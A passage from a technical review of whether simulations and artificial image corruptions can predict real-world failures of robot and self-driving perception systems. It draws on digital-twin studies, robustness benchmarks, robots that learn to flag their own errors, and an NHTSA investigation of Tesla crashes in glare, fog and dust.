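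Averages from unmatched images would have been misleading. The network was right on 17.5% of rendered bowls against a plain white background, compared with 84% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls. For baseballs, the figures were 100% and 66%. ImageNet's photographs show different bowls in different surroundings, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the rendering.

Agreement tended to be better for objects made of simple, non-metallic materials, such as a mug or a sandal, than for a hammer or a drill. Metal is hard to copy because its look depends on what it reflects. Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* that software that builds 3D models from photographs often has trouble with shiny, black or featureless surfaces. Simulation may therefore give less reliable labels for a robot that handles tools or cutlery than for one that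 handles crockery.

The even split between successes and failures also makes the 85% figure look more useful than it would be where failures are rare. Suppose the network fails on 100 of 1,000 simulated scenes, and 85% of the failures and 85% of the successes have the same outcome in reality. Then 85 of the simulated failures would also be real failures, but so would 135 of the 900 simulated successes. The simulator's labels would identify only 85 of the 220 real failures, or 39%.

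The experiment also can't reveal failures caused by things missing from the simulator, since every scene started as a rendering. It covered single objects standing still in one room, a far simpler setting than a street.

### A small car and its digital twin

On a moving robot, each steering error changes the next image, so small differences between simulation and reality can grow. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car, its camera and its track. Neural networks steered the car from the camera images, and its only task was to stay on the track, which was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide.

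The researchers trained three network designs separately on images from the virtual and the physical track, which gave six networks. Each drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then applied 19 artificial corruptions, at five severities, to the camera images as the car drove, for a total of 285 laps in each environment.

| Corruption | Laps in each environment | Virtual laps without a failure | Physical laps without a failure |
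|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

Overall, the car failed on 69% of virtual laps and 72% of physical ones. The physical failures were more serious, since the car left the track and didn't recover on 191 physical laps, compared with 152 virtual ones. Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation were much more harmful to the physical car, so a simulator would have understated the danger of bad light.

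As with the ten foggy streets, the virtual and physical failure rates were similar, but the individual laps agreed much less. Each lap could end in success, a failure from which the car recovered, or a failure from which it didn't. Stocco and colleagues count matching outcomes in 165 of the 285 pairs, or 58%. Given the totals for each outcome, about 45% of pairs would match even if the virtual and physical results were unrelated.

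The study's design limits what it can show about failure predictors in two ways. The virtual and physical cars used separately trained networks, so some mismatches may come from training. Two networks trained on the same physical track might also disagree, but the study didn't test this. The corruptions were also artificial in both environments, so the experiment tests whether results carry over from a virtual track to a physical one, but not whether artificial fog affects a network the way real fog does.

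Even without corruptions, the physical car drove less smoothly than the simulated one and its networks were more uncertain, although the distributions of steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable. An alarm with an uncertainty threshold set in the simulator would probably go off too often on the physical car.

Stocco and colleagues also tested adversarial perturbations meant to make the networks steer the wrong way. The virtual car completed 4 of 36 laps without a failure, and the physical car completed 14. One network design didn't fail on any physical lap. The researchers suggest that the clean, predictable pixels of rendered images are easier to attack than noisy real ones. A predictor trained on adversarial failures from a simulator may therefore predict failures that wouldn't happen with a real camera.

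They propose using the simulator to decide which physical tests to run. Of the tests that succeed in simulation, engineers would repeat on the real car only those in which the network's uncertainty was above the median. Using the median halves the number of physical tests by definition, so the benefit depends on how many real failures are in the discarded half.

### Combining two simulators

Digital twins are expensive, and many companies test with general-purpose simulators that don't copy any particular car. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which two commercial simulators gave inconsistent results for the same pedestrian detection system. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be a quirk of its software.

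Biagiola and colleagues therefore combined two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and tested how well the pair predicted failures in a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale car. They generated roads that varied in the number and sharpness of their curves, and grouped similar roads. The same network drove them in both simulators. For each group, they multiplied the two failure rates. If the car failed on 90% of the roads in a group in one simulator and on none in the other, the combined rate was zero. In one such group, whose roads had three curves, the car failed only in Udacity, and the roads proved safe in the twin.

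For three network designs, the two simulators' combined failure rate correlated with the twin's at 0.57 to 0.71. This is a stronger test than comparing averages across networks, because it measures whether a single network fails on the same kinds of road. The correlation fell to between 0.42 and 0.46 when a neural network made the rendered images look like photographs, possibly because the networks trained on those images drove better and left fewer failures to compare. They completed 95% of a set of test roads, against 69% for the others. In four of the six cases, the combined rate correlated more strongly with the twin's than either simulator's rate did alone.

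The multiplication removes false failures but also discards any failure that only one simulator can reproduce. A training set built this way would have cleaner labels but less variety. The reference was also a simulation, so the correlations show only that two simulators can predict a third. The same research group's comparison of a digital twin with its physical car is a reason not to treat these correlations as evidence about real roads.

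*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a method for predicting how well a robot's control policy will perform in unfamiliar conditions while running the policy only in normal ones. An anomaly detector measures how unusual the conditions are, with a statistical guarantee on its false alarm rate. The method could help engineers decide which conditions to test first. But like other methods that look for unusual images, it can miss failures on ordinary ones.

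### Studies that found a weak link

Results for image classifiers are much less favourable. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. They point out that a more accurate network usually does better on every test set. Scores on corrupted and natural images will therefore correlate even if no network is especially resistant to damage.

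To remove this effect, they fitted a curve to 78 ordinary networks. It gives the accuracy to expect on a shifted set of images from a network's accuracy on the standard test set. A network's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the standard images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β is the fitted curve. If ordinary networks with 76% accuracy on the standard images typically reach 64% on the shifted ones, a network with the same standard accuracy that reaches 66% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

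Taori and colleagues measured how robust specially trained networks were to artificial corruptions and to ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test. The correlation between the two was only 0.24. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average of all corruptions, but none was a consistent predictor. Training on those corruptions also didn't make networks substantially more robust to new photographs.

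In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) found higher correlations, which depended on the choice of corruptions. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, grouping corruptions together when training on one also helped against another. They assembled thousands of random test sets from these categories. For 21 networks, they compared the drop in accuracy on each set with the drop on five collections of unaltered images: new photographs, objects in odd positions, sketches, artworks, and photographs that earlier networks had got wrong.

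| Artificial test set | Average correlation with the five natural sets |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.71 to 0.80 |

Variety helped even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. In a separate check, networks' drops in accuracy under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories. This fits Kar and colleagues' finding that different corruptions cause different errors.

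The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated networks' raw scores, Laugros and colleagues the drop in accuracy, and Taori and colleagues the part of the score that general accuracy doesn't explain. These measures can rank networks differently. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one network falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images and another from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted images, but its drop is almost three times as large.

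The 0.759 correlation for segmentation could therefore largely reflect the networks' general quality. If their scores on artificial and real weather each correlated at 0.85 with their scores on clean images, general quality alone would produce a correlation of 0.72 between the artificial and real scores. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report a correlation with this effect removed. But general quality can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have raised the correlations for fog and night.

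The studies also used different kinds of real images. Artificial snow imitates the real snow in ACDC's photographs, but no corruption imitates the difference between two collections of web photographs or between a photograph and a sketch. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier evidence that resistance to artificial blur predicts resistance to real blur well. Corruptions may therefore be a better stand-in for weather and camera faults than for new places and objects. Because the result for fog was weak, engineers still have to check each corruption against the real condition.

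Raw scores may be good enough for an engineer choosing a perception model, who wants the network that works best in snow, whether it does so through special robustness or general quality. For a failure predictor, what matters is whether the same network fails on the same images under artificial and real conditions. Neither side of the dispute answers this, because all three studies compare only the networks' average scores.

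### Whether the standard corruptions still break large models

Corruptions can be used to produce failures only if they still cause the vision model to fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their corruptions to be new to networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Many current networks are trained instead on very large collections of web images, and Li, Klein and colleagues easily found noisy, blurred and foggy pictures in one such collection, LAION.

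Researchers tested 58 networks on photographs from 16 broad classes. Average accuracy under the standard corruptions stayed close to or above 60%, even with small, older networks included, and the scores of the stronger networks levelled off. The researchers then designed six new distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Accuracy fell much further on these, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models from 2024, also performed poorly.

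The scores are low partly because Li, Klein and colleagues set the highest severity so that either people or a standard network could only guess. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best of them. At high severities, some images may no longer contain enough information to identify the object.

Perception models for robots remain more vulnerable. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), by the same research group as the weather comparison, tested 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors. Newer networks are more accurate on clean images, but their resistance to corruption hasn't improved as much. Transformer-based networks were more robust than older convolutional ones. Even InternImage, which generalised better than the other segmentation networks, lost a lot of accuracy. Large models that control robots directly can also fail easily, as OpenVLA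 did when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

As perception models learn from more varied images, moderate corruptions will produce fewer failures. If a model fails on 2% of corrupted images, a set of 10,000 contains only 200 failures. Raising the severity can produce more, but on images much worse than a working camera usually delivers. The six LAION-C distortions would have the same drawback, because a delivery robot won't encounter images like a street cut into vertical lines. Unusual viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds, which caused many of the failures in 3DB, may be a better source because robots do encounter them. But Leclerc and colleagues tested only a small classifier, so it isn't clear how often such scenes would cause a current large model to fail.

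## What robots in service fail on

Whether a predictor should train on fog, clutter or broken lenses depends on what makes robots fail in ordinary use. Some of the evidence comes from research robots that log their own errors, and some from crash investigations.

### A drone among trees

Daftry and colleagues flew a small drone through dense woodland in Pittsburgh, on a light tether that US regulations required. The drone steered using one forward-facing camera. Software estimated depth by comparing successive frames as the drone moved, and a planner checked 78 possible five-metre paths for collisions.

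To find errors without human labelling, the researchers mounted a stereo camera beside the single camera and ran the planner on the depth maps from both. They scored each image by the share of paths that the single-camera system correctly judged clear or blocked, treating the stereo result as the truth. A wrong distance to a tree trunk therefore counted only if it changed whether a path was judged clear or blocked. They collected 60,000 images in several places, in summer and winter, and held back 10,000 of them as unbroken sequences.

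The predictor received the image and the movement of its pixels between frames. When the failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning. At 1.5 metres per second, it flew about 1,000 metres (roughly 11 minutes) on average before the pilot had to step in, significantly farther than an earlier single-camera system. The predictor also identified bad depth maps better than the depth software's own uncertainty estimate did.

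In the test flights, the predictor raised alarms on over-exposed images, fast rotation and open ground, which the training images had not shown. The researchers inferred these causes by looking at the flagged images. They had no ground-truth depth for those flights, so they could not count false alarms or missed failures. The alarms on open ground may have been false, raised because the scene was unfamiliar even though the depth map was good enough.

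Image corruptions can reproduce only part of what goes wrong when a camera rotates quickly. They can add motion blur, but a camera that only rotates also produces no parallax, the shift between near and far objects that reveals their distance. Without parallax, the software can't recover depth even from two sharp frames. To reproduce this failure, researchers need a simulated camera that moves through a scene, or real video.

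### A campus robot that labels its own errors

Rabiee and Biswas drove a small wheeled robot more than 7 kilometres around a university campus, indoors and outdoors, over one week. The robot estimated its position by matching distinctive points between camera images. Once it had seen a point several times, it could calculate where that point should have appeared in each image, and the error was the distance from there to the matched point. The researchers used only stretches where the robot's position estimate agreed with a separate one from a laser scanner.

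A network learned to predict from the image which areas would produce large errors, and the positioning software gave points in those areas less weight. The network predicted large errors for the robot's own shadow, reflections, lens flare, pedestrians, and fine textures such as asphalt and leaves, although nobody had listed these causes beforehand.

The corners of the robot's own shadow are sharp and easy to match, so they don't lower an image quality score. They mislead the software because they move with the robot while the ground stays still. None of the 15 common corruptions reproduces this motion, but a simulator can if it models the robot's body and the sun.

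With the predictor, the average distance between tracking losses rose from 357 to 621 metres, and the position error fell from 9.2% to 5.9%. These figures are based on few losses, only about 20 without the predictor and 11 with it even if all 7 kilometres had been test data. The test drives were separate from the training drives but covered the same kinds of surroundings, so they don't show how well the predictor would work on another campus.

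The original software never lost track on KITTI, the road recordings on which Ramanagopal and colleagues tested their classifier, and the predictor made almost no difference there. A popular dataset of real recordings can therefore contain none of the failures that a robot meets on an ordinary campus.

The method also partly avoids the scarcity of failures. The robot's shadow constantly causes matching errors, but the robot loses its position only when most of the matched points lie on the shadow. Training the network on the frequent small errors helps prevent the rare large one. This works only where the small errors look like the large ones. A glass door that the robot encounters only once provides no frequent small errors to learn from.

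In a second experiment, Rabiee and Biswas compared the robot's stereo depth with readings from a depth camera over 1.4 kilometres. They grouped the image patches flagged by the predictor according to similarity. One group contained reflections and glare, and the other contained the dark stripes at the foot of walls. Reflections in puddles made the robot report obstacles that weren't there. Because the groups contain only flagged patches, they cannot show a cause that the predictor always missed. The comparison also misses errors that the depth camera shares.

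### New buildings and new towns

Rabiee and Biswas trained a failure predictor for a depth network in a simulated city, then tested it in an unfamiliar simulated residential area. They counted depth errors above 1 metre as failures. The predictor's recall fell from 0.87 to 0.82 in the new area. These figures appear to average the share of failures recognised and the share of correct pixels recognised, because another method that flagged almost nothing scored 0.50. The recall of an ensemble of three depth networks fell less, from 0.85 to 0.83, but the ensemble took about 15 times as long per image.

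Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, tested a larger robot in buildings it had not seen in training. The robot used two networks. The first, trained using a depth camera, flagged image patches where the stereo depth was probably wrong. The second received only those patches, with the rest of the image blank, and estimated the probability that the robot would crash or get stuck. Its training labels came from moments when a human operator had intervened. The robot then chose routes that avoided likely failures.

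The researchers tested it in a 60-square-metre maze and on a whole building floor of more than 400 square metres. They compared it with a planner that learned only from places where the robot had already failed.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with predictor | Completed with failure history only | Failures avoided with predictor | Failures avoided with failure history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
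| Maze | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor | 20 | 20 | 16 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

This is the best evidence here that a predictor can work in new places, but the predictor was trained on real errors. The researchers set up the maze themselves, and the obstacles that caused failures had blank or reflective surfaces. The 17 failures came from only a few obstacles, which the robot could meet repeatedly, so they are weaker evidence than 17 unrelated failures would be.

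In a simulated town that differed from the training town, a version of the system correctly predicted just over 70% of failures. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from the training examples, much as the runway predictor missed failures caused by unfamiliar yellow lines. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network on whole images. It matched the two-step system in the training town but did much worse in the new one, probably because blanking out most of the image kept the two-step system from memorising its surroundings. Blanking out might also remove some of the scenery that distinguishes a simulator from a real street, but the researchers did not test a simulator-trained version on the physical robot.

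### Scenes that people chose because the model failed

Many failures happen even in good light with a good camera. In *iTeach*, Jaykumar P, Salvato and colleagues (2024) examined a segmentation model that outlines each object in view so that a robot can pick it up. The model was trained on synthetic images of objects on tables. A person walked beside the robot wearing a mixed-reality headset that showed the model's outlines over the real objects, and steered towards cluttered places where the outlines were likely to be wrong.

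When the person saw an error, the robot filmed for 5 to 10 seconds while the person moved the objects apart. The person then marked the objects in the last frame, where they were separated, and software carried the labels back through the video to the earlier, cluttered frames. About 20 seconds of human effort produced 150 to 300 labelled frames.

The researchers scored several versions of the model from 0 to 100. Each score combined the share of objects the model outlined well with how closely the outlined areas and their edges matched the objects.

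| Training | Laboratory benchmark | Scenes chosen for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 83.4 | 29.3 |
| Also real images of a robot pushing objects, first set | 85.6 | 26.9 |
| Also real images of a robot pushing objects, second set | 89.0 | 39.9 |
| Also images from scenes where the model failed | 87.8 | 67.8 |

The low scores in the last column show that a good laboratory score can reveal little about how a model will do on a cluttered sofa or staircase. They aren't an estimate of the failure rate in service, because people deliberately looked for failures and the 902 test frames came from only three scenes. Adding real images helped much less than adding images of the right scenes. The second and third versions were trained on images from a real robot, yet one of them did slightly worse on the difficult scenes than the model trained only on synthetic images.

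Jaykumar P and colleagues attribute the failures to clutter, objects that hide one another, and unfamiliar objects. Image corruptions don't change any of these, but a simulator can produce all of them if its designers have enough 3D models and pile them up messily, much as Tobin and colleagues did with their distractors.

An engineer could run the perception model on these labelled frames, mark its errors and train a failure predictor on them. The researchers instead used the frames to improve the segmentation model. After 30 training scenes, its score rose from 26.1 to 80.7 in a series of shorter training rounds. They also used the test scenes to choose between versions, so the final score is probably too high. If the gain is real, a predictor for the improved model would need to be trained on new failures.

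The software failed to carry the labels back correctly in 5 of 40 training scenes, usually because objects hid each other heavily or moved a long way between frames. The model also struggles with hidden objects, so discarding the badly labelled scenes would remove some of the hardest cases, where labels matter most.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash investigations cover robots the public uses, but only after a serious failure. NHTSA (2026) has widened its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software to an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and the investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla. Besides the nine crashes already listed, the agency was checking six more for a possible link, according to a Reuters report relayed in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

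NHTSA learned from Tesla's responses of further crashes in similar conditions. In each one, the software either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A predictor that follows detected cars from frame to frame, like Ramanagopal and colleagues' classifier, could flag only the vehicles the software had detected and then lost.

Until mid-2021, Tesla combined its cameras with radar, which might have found vehicles that the cameras missed. When it began to rely on cameras alone, it introduced a system to detect when their view had degraded. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to a company document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

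Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. In April 2025, it said that direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which vehicles. The crashes are therefore evidence about the versions installed at the time, and the current version may do better.

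The investigation also concerns how early a warning comes, which many tests of predictors ignore. NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes before it disengages. Scoring each image separately gives a flag one frame before impact as much credit as one raised five seconds earlier, although a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 139 metres in that time.

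NHTSA's summary of its findings doesn't describe how Tesla trained the degradation detector, so the crashes aren't evidence for or against training on manufactured failures. They do establish that glare, fog and airborne dust matter in service. The absence of rain and darkness from that list means little, because NHTSA's July letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness.

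### Failures that leave no report

NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes through mandatory crash reports or the news media. If the software misses a car and the driver brakes in time, there is usually no crash to report. The record therefore depends on both how often the software fails and how often the driver notices the danger.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the list of causes. Suppose the software misses the car ahead 10,000 times in clear weather and 1,000 times in fog. The driver fails to brake in one of every 10,000 misses in clear weather, but in one of every 100 in fog, where the driver can't see well either. The record then contains one crash in clear weather and ten in fog, although the software missed ten times as many cars in clear weather. Fog would deserve the attention of a company whose cars have drivers, but a delivery robot with the same misses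 and no driver would have most of its collisions in clear weather.

NHTSA also lacks the figures needed to calculate a failure rate. It has asked Tesla how far its vehicles drove each month in each driving mode, but the answer wouldn't show how many of those kilometres were in fog or towards a low sun.

Research robots record smaller errors, including those that cause no accident, but only when a second sensor or a person detects them. The robots also operated in few places, namely one area of woodland, one campus and a few buildings. Their operators presumably kept the cameras well maintained, which may be why scratched or muddy lenses are not among the listed causes. Fault toolkits imitate these lens problems in dozens of ways, so it would be useful to know how often they occur on delivery robots and cars.

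The last column of the table below covers predictors trained on manufactured examples. "None known" does not rule out unpublished tests by companies.

| Cause | Documented in use? | Do current tools produce it? | Tested on real cases after manufactured training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, lens flare, over-exposure | Yes: Tesla crashes, drone, campus robot | Partly: fault toolkits and some weather simulations include glare, and the common corruptions only brighten the image | Over-exposure: yes, but to detect damaged images, not errors. Glare: none known |
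| Fog | Yes: Tesla crashes | Yes: corruption sets and simulators | None known for failure predictors |
| Airborne dust | Yes: Tesla crashes | Not in the common corruptions | None known |
| Fast rotation | Yes: drone | Blur: yes. Loss of parallax: only with a moving simulated camera | None known |
| Reflections from floors and puddles | Yes: campus and indoor robots | Simulators that model reflections | None known, though training on real errors carried over to new buildings |
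| Blank surfaces, dark wall edges | Yes: campus and indoor robots | Simulators | None known, though training on real errors carried over for blank obstacles |
| The robot's own shadow, pedestrians, fine textures | Yes: campus robot | Simulators that include them | None known |
| Clutter, hidden or unfamiliar objects | Yes, in scenes that people sought out | Simulators and scene generators, but not image corruptions | Partly: a gripper's predictor worked on mugs that it had not met in training |
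| Dirt or damage on the lens | Not in these records | Yes: fault toolkits | Lens dirt: yes, but with poor results from generated dirt alone |
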